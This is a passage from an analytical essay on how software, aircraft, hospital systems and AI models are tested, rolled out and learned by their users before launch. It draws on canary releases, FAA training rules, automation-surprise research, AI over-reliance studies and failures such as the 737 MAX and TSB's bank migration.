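EASA went further in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, focuses on systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

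EASA's approach includes what it calls learning assurance, which requires developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and check that the model still performs properly on the aircraft's hardware. This suits a narrow task such as recognising a runway, because engineers can list the kinds of weather, lighting and approach angle that matter. It would be much harder for a system that accepts any request in ordinary language.

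### Releasing software to a few users first

The owner of an online service can replace its software within minutes and often restore the old version as quickly. Commercial developers therefore run automated tests whenever they change the code, then let real users expose some of the remaining faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, explains that the test environment is never identical to the live one and that tests probably won't cover every situation.

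Google uses canarying, in which a small share of users receives a new version of the software while everyone else keeps the old one, and engineers compare how the two perform. If the new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but handles only 5 per cent of traffic, it causes failures in 1 per cent of all requests. Monitoring software can detect the difference and trigger a rollback, which restores the old version.

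Larger rollouts have several stages. Microsoft describes a team that releases first to its own staff, then to customers who use a wide range of features, and then to progressively larger groups. In most cases, Microsoft recommends waiting about 24 hours, including a period of peak use, between stages. Developers can also install a feature but leave it switched off until they are ready to test it on a particular group.

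The more people use a service, the more faults each day of a limited rollout is likely to expose. If a service has a million sessions a day, a 1 per cent rollout gives the new version 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 would then appear about once a day on average. It would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing on the first day and a 95 per cent chance of appearing within three days, or about 30,000 sessions.

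One occurrence is enough if it produces an error message that engineers have never seen before. But suppose the users just see a page fail to load, which already happens in one session in 1,000. The fault raises the failures among the test group from about 10 a day to 11, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Let b be the old failure rate and f the extra rate from the new fault. If engineers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault, the number of sessions they need is approximately:

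n = [1.645√b + 0.84√(b + f)]² / f²

With b at 0.001 and f at 0.0001, n is about 640,000 sessions. For the service in the example, that takes 64 days. Busier services need less time:

| Total sessions a day | Sessions a day in a 1 per cent rollout | Time for a 95 per cent chance that the fault appears | Time to distinguish it from existing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3 days | 64 days |
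| 10 million | 100,000 | 7 hours | 6.4 days |
| 100 million | 1 million | 43 minutes | 15 hours |

In each case the fault affects about 64 sessions before engineers can distinguish it from existing failures. Releasing the new version to more users would speed up detection, but about the same number of sessions would be affected by then. A small rollout limits the number of further sessions affected while engineers decide what to do. On the busiest service in the table, an hour's delay would affect about four more sessions after a 1 per cent release, compared with more than 400 after a full release.

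More traffic won't reveal every kind of fault sooner. A program that gradually uses up memory may take days to crash, and one that miscalculates monthly bills may seem to work until the end of the month. Google also warns that engineers may miss performance problems if they release at a quiet time of day, and that badly chosen measurements can cause false alarms or let a faulty version through.

Slack, a workplace messaging company, has published evidence that better monitoring and rollback can help. *Deploy Safety* reports that Slack's own changes triggered 73 per cent of incidents that affected customers. The company's engineers set out to detect and correct faults automatically within 10 minutes, and to catch bad releases before they reached 10 per cent of its machines. By January 2025, the hours of customer disruption from such incidents had fallen 90 per cent from their peak in early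 2024.

Slack's engineers saw a dramatic improvement after they introduced automatic rollbacks. The comparison starts from the worst quarter, so it probably exaggerates the improvement, and Slack chose which medium-severity incidents to count. The engineers also found that colleagues were reluctant to use unfamiliar rollback tools during an emergency, so the company had to train them repeatedly and encourage them to use the tools in ordinary work.

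### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike staged some releases of its security software, Falcon, but not others. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions gradually, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also released small content files describing the kinds of suspicious activity Falcon should look for. The company sent these to all customers at once to protect them quickly from new attacks.

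On 19 July 2024, one of these files made computers crash, and then crash again when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start properly often could not receive the correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, a part of Falcon introduced in February expected 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had tested this part, including under heavy load, and had released several content files for it without trouble. But the tests and earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond the 20 inputs, which caused the crash.

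An automatic checker approved the July file because it was built on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21 items. CrowdStrike relied on this check, the earlier tests and the success of previous files, and did not try the new file on a working Windows computer before sending it out. A test on a few machines would have revealed a fault this common.

CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and the checker, and made Falcon check that an item existed before reading it. It also expanded its testing of content files, began releasing them in stages, gave customers more control over when they received them, and hired outside firms to review its code and processes.

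There is a good argument for releasing a fix quickly when attackers are already exploiting a weakness. Microsoft lets fixes for its most severe faults skip the usual stages, but only on affected systems. Fixes for the next most severe faults must still go to Microsoft's own staff first. CrowdStrike's mistake was to treat every routine content update as too urgent for even a brief trial.

### Are frequent small releases safer?

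Many software engineers believe that releasing more often makes each release safer. A release with three changes is easier to investigate and reverse than one with 300. Google and Microsoft both make this argument. If they are right, a company under pressure to release quickly should make smaller changes, though this helps only if the work can be divided.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now run by Google that has surveyed software professionals regularly since 2014. The surveys cover how often teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause failures, and how long recovery takes. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used the early surveys to argue that the teams that released fastest also had more stable software.

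DORA's 2024 report only partly supports the argument. The best-performing group released whenever it wanted to, and about 5 per cent of its changes caused failures. The worst released between once a month and once every six months, with a failure rate of about 40 per cent. But among the groups in between, teams that released between once a day and once a week reported a failure rate of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for teams that released between once a week and once a month.

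The surveys also rely on people's estimates of their own teams' performance, and they can't easily separate the effects of frequent releases from those of skilled engineers, good automated tests or a product that is simple to change. A team with all three could release often because its software was already reliable. In its 2024 report, DORA also found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable releases, and suggested that AI might be encouraging developers to make larger changes. In 2025 it found that AI use was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability.

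A faster team can have more failures in total even if 5 per cent of its releases fail, compared with 40 per cent of a slower team's. A team that releases ten times every working day makes about 200 releases a month, and at 5 per cent, ten of them fail. A team that releases once a month with a 40 per cent failure rate has a failure about every two and a half months. But DORA's best group typically recovered in less than an hour, so the fast team's ten failures would cause less than ten hours of disruption a month. The worst group took at least a week, so the slow team would average at least 67 hours a month. The fast team is clearly preferable for a photo-sharing service. If a single failure could kill someone or release confidential records, having 25 times as many failures might matter more than recovering quickly.

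## How much practice do users need before a new system goes live?

Airline pilots in the United States who qualify on a new type of aircraft must fly it for 100 hours in ordinary service within the next four months. Hospital doctors may get only a few hours of training before a new records system goes live. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, most users get no practice at all. Flying is more dangerous than most uses of a chatbot, which explains part of the difference. But aviation regulators also test the training itself. Before they recommend a course, they can have pilots take it and check whether those pilots can fly the aircraft.

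### How the FAA decides what pilots must learn

To captain a large aircraft or a jet, a pilot needs a type rating for it, which is a permanent entry on the pilot's certificate. When a manufacturer develops a new or modified aircraft, a group of FAA staff called a Flight Standardization Board decides whether it needs its own type rating and what training to recommend. The FAA explains the method in *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), which is guidance, not law.

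If the new aircraft resembles an existing one, pilots who already fly the old one may need to learn only the differences. The board sorts these into five levels:

| Level | What the pilot has to learn | Minimum training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Facts that a pilot can pick up alone | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | Facts that need explaining | A lecture, video or computer course | A new audio system |
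| C | How to operate one system | Practice on a device that simulates that system | A new way of tuning the radios |
| D | Several skills used together in flight | A training device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Skills that need a highly realistic setting | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Major differences in handling |

The levels specify how pilots learn, not how many hours they need. Level A is only for differences that are obvious and easy to adapt to, or that would do no harm if the pilot forgot them. Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating.

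The manufacturer proposes the levels, and the board can test the proposal on pilots who fly the old aircraft but haven't trained on the new one. They fly a set of manoeuvres in the old aircraft and then in the new one, or in simulators. If they perform acceptably in both, the differences can be Level D or lower. If they don't, the new aircraft gets Level E and its own type rating. The board can skip this test when it is clear from the data that the handling hasn't changed.

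In the next test, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and then a flight check. They then fly a realistic route, with typical weather and air traffic control, because the check tests their skills only in a limited and highly structured setting. If they do badly because the course was inadequate, the manufacturer can revise it and the board can test the revised course on different pilots.

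Estimates of how much practice users need depend on who takes part in the tests. A course that is long enough for a test pilot may be too short for a new first officer. According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the airline pilots in the FAA's evaluations used to come mostly from American carriers and didn't necessarily represent a range of skill. Congress changed this after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that since December 2021 FAA policy has been to include pilots of varying experience from American and foreign airlines.

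Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new model after a short course, so manufacturers have a reason to aim for a low level of required training, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. That level also depends on which aircraft the new model is compared with. As in certification, small changes can add up, so the FAA now says it is imperative to choose a comparison that covers the changes made over the whole life of the design.

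A manufacturer in a hurry can ask the board to run its tests during the reliability flights needed for certification. The FAA prefers to finish the reliability flights first. If an aircraft fails a reliability flight, the board may have to pause or repeat its tests, and it may never see the final version of the flight manual.

### The first 100 hours in service

After the course, pilots must gain operating experience by doing their own job under supervision on real flights. The minimum is 25 hours for initial training on the group of aircraft that includes jets (FAA, 2013). A rule published in the Federal Register (1995) also requires at least four complete flights, and pilots must fly at least two of them themselves.

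These hours count towards the 100 hours of consolidation required by section 121.434 of the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations defines consolidation as becoming more proficient in newly acquired knowledge and skills through practice. Pilots normally have 120 days to complete it, so they can't spread the flights out so much that they forget what they have learned. Under the rules on simulators, even the most realistic ones can't replace any of these hours. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows the FAA to adjust the requirement for pilots who already fly a closely related aircraft.

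At two hours a flight, a pilot makes 50 flights in 100 hours, enough to encounter some bad weather, busy airports and late changes of runway. But a situation that arises once in 1,000 hours has only about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in that time. Pilots have to practise rare emergencies in a simulator, where the instructor can produce one on demand.

### What experienced pilots misunderstood

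By the 1980s, computers on many new airliners could control the aircraft's speed, height and route. Pilots chose between modes, such as holding a set height or following a programmed descent, and the system sometimes switched modes by itself. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how well pilots understood these systems. With Charles Billings, they used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

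Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, ten times the consolidation requirement. The other six were about to finish their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers planted problems in the flight to reveal particular misunderstandings, and an observer recorded the pilots' actions and answers to questions.

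Most pilots could handle routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the instructor asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed it is still increasing power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. When the researchers asked about this step directly, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Of the four who had included the step, one didn't know what it was for.

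The pilots had similar trouble with the landing approach. The researchers asked them how to leave the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Seven didn't know how, and seven others suggested at least one method that wouldn't have worked. When the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indications had disappeared.

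The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. All 14 could program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, for example, but only one of the six trainees could. The experienced pilots were also less likely to enter a new target and then forget to switch on the mode that would follow it. But they were not much better at abandoning a take-off, which a thousand hours of flying had given them little chance to practise. The study was small, and some pilots might have done better at the aborted take-off if they had performed it instead of describing it.

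Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and the display gives little sign of what it is doing or will do next. Flight crews usually noticed a problem only when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to correct it.

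*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent: A Full-Mission Simulation Study* tested pilots in a full simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation, and found that they still made mistakes about modes. They also faced more situations where they could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the aircraft did more by itself.

### What changed in pilot training

The obvious remedy was more training, but airlines were under pressure to shorten their courses. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Some airlines saved time by teaching only a basic set of modes, which could leave pilots to learn the hardest parts on their own in service. Others taught fixed recipes for common tasks, which also saved time but were not much help in situations nobody foresaw. When training methods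 improved, airlines tended to use the improvement to shorten courses rather than to make pilots better.

Woods and Sarter recommended that pilots keep practising with the automation throughout their careers, in a wide range of situations. They also wanted manufacturers to remove unnecessary modes and make the displays clearer. I think these design changes are at least as important as the practice. A display that shows what the aircraft is about to do helps every crew on every flight, while training has to reach each pilot separately and wears off.

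The FAA published a report on these problems in 1996, and a joint working group with industry updated it in 2013. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) turned the resulting recommendations into voluntary guidance for airlines. It makes every pilot on the crew responsible for knowing where the aircraft is and where it should be, and for being able to fly it by hand. It advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also advises instructors to teach each procedure as part of controlling the aircraft's path, so that pilots don't focus on the steps and lose track of where they are going.

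### Hospitals and the silent trial

No equivalent of the 100-hour rule applies when a hospital introduces a new electronic records system. Each hospital decides how long to train its doctors and nurses, and classroom training takes them away from patients.

The largest body of evidence comes from surveys run by KLAS, an American research company. Longhurst, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Local Investment in Training Drives Electronic Health Record User Satisfaction*, analysed responses from more than 72,000 clinicians and found that the best predictor of satisfaction was how clinicians rated their training, ahead of which product the hospital had bought. Clinicians who rated their training poorly were about three and a half times as likely to say that the system did not help them deliver good care. KLAS has also found that users tend to be less satisfied at organisations that require less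 than four hours of training.

These are opinions, however, and a doctor who dislikes the software may blame the training. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied patient outcomes instead. In *Adverse Inpatient Outcomes During the Transition to a New Electronic Health Record System*, they compared 17 American hospitals that had switched systems on a single day with 399 others nearby, and found no overall increase in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents in the 90 days after the switch. Hospitals often bring in extra support staff and book fewer appointments around the launch, so the result suggests that more help and less work can make up for some inexperience, rather than that training is unnecessary.

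Some hospitals run a silent trial before they use an AI tool that makes predictions about patients. The tool processes live cases, but the doctors treating those patients don't see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. This tests the tool under realistic conditions without letting its mistakes affect anyone's care.

In *The Silent Trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. They measured how often the model ranked an infant with an obstruction above one without. A perfect model would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The model scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored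 between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial cases.

A silent trial gives staff no practice, because they never see the tool's output. But it leaves the hospital with a record of the tool's mistakes on its own patients. Trainers could use those cases to show doctors what the mistakes look like before the tool goes live.

### Does training help people judge when to trust AI?

Someone who uses an AI model well accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Training that only makes people more suspicious may lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, so a good experiment has to measure both kinds of error.

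In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave secondary school students maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Overall, students accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this figure, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

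Doctors who had taken a longer course were also misled by a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

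Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems with AI. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers did not train anyone, so the study shows only a correlation between AI knowledge and less accurate self-assessment.

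None of these studies closely resembles pilot training. Puppart and Aru's students read an explanation, much like pilots at Level A, and then did a task that required skill. A fairer test of practice would have people work through many examples of the model's output, some of them wrong, with feedback after each one on whether they had been right to trust the model, and then test them on new cases.

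### What the law requires

European law has addressed training for AI users only in very general terms. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally required companies that provide AI systems or use them at work to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies had to take account of what their staff already knew and what they would use the system for. In its draft of what became the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, the European Commission proposed that it and national governments should only encourage companies to do this.

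Neither the original article nor the Commission's draft sets a number of hours, a test or a period of supervised use, so a company could give its staff one general talk about AI and then change the model they use every month. Article 4 also does not cover members of the public who use a chatbot at home, because it concerns a company's staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

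OpenAI switched most ChatGPT users to a new model overnight when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its conversational style. After many of them protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later said it was a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them for work.

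GPT-5 also had the three conditions that Woods and Sarter had found in cockpits. Software sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned for longer. Users had had no time to learn how this switching worked, and the screen gave them little information about which model was answering. Altman said the switching had failed for part of a day around the launch, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. He promised to make it clearer which model was in use.

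OpenAI handled the final withdrawal of GPT-4o better. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, subscribers had had about six months in which they could give the old and new models the same task and compare the results. Running two models costs the company money, but it lets users get familiar with the new one without attending a course.

### Early access for defenders

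A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers have an advantage because they need only one weakness they can exploit, while defenders have to learn to use the model, check its findings, write fixes and get customers to install them. Releasing the model to defenders first gives them time to do this.

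Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology and security companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, without releasing it to the public. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

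How much time defenders need depends largely on how fast they can make repairs. Suppose a model reports 500 possible weaknesses in a company's software, and the company's engineers can check and deal with 50 a week. The company needs a ten-week head start, however quickly the model produced the list. Engineers can learn to dismiss false alarms at a glance, but only by working with the model. If a quarter of the reports are false alarms, engineers who have learned this have 375 left to deal with and need only seven and a half weeks.

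The main weakness of such programmes is that they leave out most defenders. A small hospital or town council runs much of the same software as a large bank but is unlikely to be chosen as a partner. It benefits from the software makers' fixes if it installs them, but it gets no practice with the model and may first encounter these capabilities when somebody uses them against it.

### Practice with a system that keeps changing

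A good objection to applying any of this to AI models is that they change faster than people can form habits. A pilot's 120 days of consolidation make sense because the aircraft will be much the same for years. In Epoch AI's count, a new model took the lead about every seven weeks, so someone who always switched to the best one would change models two or three times in 120 days. What they had learned about the first model might be useless by then, or even harmful, because a user who has found one model reliable at arithmetic may stop checking its answers and then move to another that isn't reliable.

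The usual reply is that people should practise checking the answers rather than memorise how one version behaves. A lawyer can look up every case a model cites, a programmer can run the code on an example with a known result, and a doctor can write down a diagnosis before reading the model's. These habits work with any version. The FAA's guidance on automation follows the same principle. In any mode, the crew should know where the aircraft is supposed to be and be ready to take over if it is somewhere else.

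I find this reply convincing in principle, but the experiments so far give it little support. The doctors in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate a model's answers critically, but its errors still misled them. Checking also takes time. If a model saves a lawyer 30 minutes and checking its work takes 25, the lawyer will be tempted to skip the check, particularly after a long run of correct answers.

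The problem gets worse as models improve. Someone whose model makes one serious mistake in every 200 answers, and who asks it ten questions a day, will see a mistake about once every three weeks, which is very little practice at noticing them. Airlines deal with the same problem by giving pilots far more engine failures in the simulator than they will ever have in the air. An employer could similarly give staff regular sets of answers with known errors, using fresh answers whenever the model changes.

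## What has happened when a fixed date forced cuts?

The V-22 Osprey, the Boeing 737 MAX, Heathrow's Terminal 5 and TSB's new banking platform all took on passengers or customers after managers had cut tests or training to keep to a date, a budget or a promise. All four then failed badly enough to bring official investigations. The investigators documented the cuts in detail, but it is harder to show that the cuts caused the failures. These four cases also don't show how many other projects made the same cuts without failing.

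### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps wanted it to carry troops, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full-rate production around the end of 2000.

A helicopter that descends fast while hardly moving forward can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. A conventional helicopter in this state usually hits the ground hard but upright. The V-22 has a rotor on each side, so if only one loses lift, the aircraft rolls over and dives. The V-22's original test plan had 103 conditions for exploring how the aircraft handled at different speeds, weights and rates of descent, including tests of vortex ring state.

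Most of those flights never happened. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's auditors to the defence secretary, flight testing fell behind schedule as soon as it began in February 1997. Managers cut the 103 conditions to 49 to recover time and money, and pilots flew only 33 of the 49. The 16 they left out involved a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. Managers also put off the tests that map unsafe combinations of height and speed until after operational testing, and proposed to replace some flights with simulation.

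People in the programme knew the aircraft wasn't ready. The Navy's inspectors listed 40 unresolved serious deficiencies, but recommended that operational testing go ahead if the Navy approved a plan to resolve them. The officials who set the flight limits knew that vortex ring state was possible, but did not expect the aircraft to roll. The pilots had the least information. The Navy's operational testers later found that incomplete developmental testing had left the flight manual with too little warning about fast descents, and that the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control.

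On 8 April 2000, during operational testing, a V-22 with 19 Marines on board was coming in to land at Marana, Arizona. Four seconds before impact it was at 280 feet, moving forward at 37 knots, according to a Pentagon briefing republished by FAS, a scientists' organisation. One rotor lost lift, the aircraft rolled, and everyone on board died.

Investigators blamed pilot error. The aviation journalist Lewis reported that the crew had descended far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet a minute at 40 knots. This is a serious objection to blaming the cuts, since a pilot who breaks a published limit might also have ignored a better-tested one. But the Pentagon's test director found that pilots who crossed the limit might get no recognisable warning before the aircraft began to roll. Pilots are likely to treat a limit differently if they know that crossing it can turn the aircraft over. The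 missing tests could have taught them this, although nobody can know whether that knowledge would have saved this crew.

A second crash in December 2000, which began with a hydraulic leak, killed four more Marines. The Pentagon deferred the production decision, and the V-22 did not fly again until May 2002.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient version of the Airbus A320. It planned to sell the aircraft as an update that existing 737 pilots could fly without more simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737, according to a passage from the congressional investigation quoted by AirInsight.

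The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. In 2016 engineers redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds as well. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing thus mainly cut familiarisation. Pilots took a computer course on the differences between the MAX and the earlier 737 that did not mention MCAS.

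Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In a simulator session early in development, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The result appeared in six internal reports over several years, KTVQ reported. Boeing never told the FAA or its customers about it, and the FAA's rules did not require it to. In 2016 one engineer watched a pilot struggle in a simulator and asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Another employee questioned why it relied on a single sensor. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing did not change the design or the training in response to what it had learned about pilots' reactions.

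Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Each time, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars. According to CBS News, it would have lost at most $400 million on the Southwest contract if the FAA had required simulator training. The FAA did require that training when the MAX returned to service.

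This case fits the pattern of a late project less well than the other three, because Boeing delivered the first MAX in May 2017, slightly ahead of schedule. The fixed commitment was a promise about training, made years before anyone knew how the final version of MCAS would behave. After that, adding training would have been very expensive.

The 737 MAX crashes had causes besides schedule and cost. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report of the main inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, summarised its conclusions as failures by engineers, deception by the company and significant errors by the regulator. More time would not have helped much if Boeing had still kept quiet about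 the same problem.

### Heathrow Terminal 5

BAA, Heathrow's owner, built the £4.3 billion Terminal 5 for British Airways. The airline planned to move all its operations there in one go when the terminal opened on 27 March 2008, after trials with staff and members of the public.

Construction of Heathrow's Terminal 5 ran late, but the opening date did not change. British Airways later admitted that it should not have made up for the delays by cutting time for testing and familiarisation, according to The Register's *MPs decry Heathrow T5 fiasco* (2008). The airline's chief executive, Willie Walsh, told MPs that the construction delays had compromised training and that staff had not had enough chance to get to know the terminal. The airline reduced the risk a little by moving only its short-haul flights on the first day.

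Walsh knew about the problems before the opening and had discussed a delay, according to RTÉ's *BA aware of Terminal 5 problems in advance*. BAA's chairman told the same inquiry that nothing had indicated a need to postpone, FlightGlobal reported. Two weeks before the opening, BAA's strategy director had promised that the baggage system would work perfectly on the first day. BA and BAA don't seem to have shared what they knew. MPs were astonished that nobody thought of holding joint operations meetings until things had started to go wrong, according to UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008).

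On opening day, staff had trouble with parking, security checks and access to the building, and the baggage system broke down. The problems affected 36,584 passengers, and workers had to sort 23,205 bags by hand. British Airways cancelled more than 500 flights in the first days, according to Travel Weekly's *Terminal 5 opening a ‘national embarassment’, say MPs*, and postponed its long-haul move from April to June or later.

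BAA did test the baggage system. TravelMole's *BAA accepts some blame for Terminal 5 fiasco* reported its chief executive's claim that the company had run the system at full load about 20 times. BAA later suspected that the test bags had been too uniform, whereas passengers brought bags of all shapes and sizes. If so, another 20 runs with the same bags would have revealed very little. The shortage of staff practice is a much clearer example of harm caused by the deadline, and both companies' admissions support this. The House of Commons Transport Committee (2008) found serious failings at both.

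### TSB's bank migration

TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to Lloyds, its former owner. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new platform. TSB expected the move to save £160 million a year. It could have stayed on Lloyds' systems until July 2024, so no outside party forced the 2017 date on it.

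British regulators fined TSB after its migration failed. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers, criticised the bank's plan as "insufficiently 'left-to-right'". A left-to-right plan sets the date according to how long the work will take, but TSB had largely chosen the date first and fitted the work to it. The bank adopted the plan in March 2016, when it was already several months behind. On 20 September 2017 it decided that it needed a new plan, and nine days later, before finishing that plan, it announced that it would migrate in the first three months of 2018.

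The new plan soon slipped too. Test phases meant to run in sequence ran in parallel or changed in scope, and the last tests finished the day before TSB decided to go ahead. The most damaging cut was to tests of the platform's two data centres running together, as they were supposed to do in service. Somebody decided to reduce these tests around the end of February 2018. One of the centres already supported live services, which the tests might have disrupted. TSB treated the reduction as a purely technical matter and never assessed the risk of not testing.

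How much the board knew is disputed. In BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Paul Pester, then chief executive, said that if the findings were right, the decision to test only one data centre had been kept from him and the rest of the board. TSB (2019) pointed to nine successful dress rehearsals, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and written assurances from suppliers. But the FCA found that the assurances were partly statements of what the suppliers expected. All but one also listed unfinished tasks or tests. The pilot involved about one employee for every 3,000 customers, far too few to show how the platform would cope under a full load.

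The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, counted 4,424 known defects still open when the system went live. TSB counted 4,396 but said only 98 of them applied to the migration. Tech Monitor reported that the lawyers rejected the lower figure because TSB had left out several major categories of defect.

TSB moved most of its customers off Lloyds' platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Every account transferred to the penny, but the two data centres differed in places where they should have been identical, and internet and mobile banking failed. Customers turned to the phone lines and branches, which had their own problems and could not handle the demand. Some people saw other customers' accounts. Fraud attacks peaked at 70 times their normal level, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. TSB could not return to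 Lloyds' platform, and its incident guides covered only the first 48 hours. Normal service did not return until 10 December.

The FCA concluded that testing both data centres together would probably have found the fault. None of the other three inquiries links what went wrong so directly to one missing test.

Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to online banking, some for weeks. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*, put the bank's cost at £330 million, while Tech Monitor gave £366 million. The FCA's fine added £29.75 million. TSB had chosen to move almost everyone at once, which Slaughter and May acknowledged was the fastest and cheapest method. IBM, which came in to help after the failure, described an earlier migration in which the bank made several trial moves and reversed them. The bank then opened the new system to project staff, other employees and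 selected customers before anyone else. TSB cautioned that IBM had been at work for only three days when it wrote its report (Finextra, *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*).

### Five ways to save time

Managers in these projects saved time or money in five different ways, and each leaves a different gap in what they know at launch.

| What managers do | Example | What they fail to learn |
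|---|---|---|
| Drop a test | TSB did not test both data centres together under load | How the system behaves in that condition |
| Test alongside unfinished work | TSB overlapped phases that it had planned to run in sequence | Whether early results still hold for the finished system |
| Simulate instead of trying the real thing | The V-22 programme proposed simulation to reduce the need for flights | Anything that the simulator's builders left out |
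| Assume that users already know enough | Boeing trained MAX pilots as if the aircraft were almost the same | How users react to what has changed |
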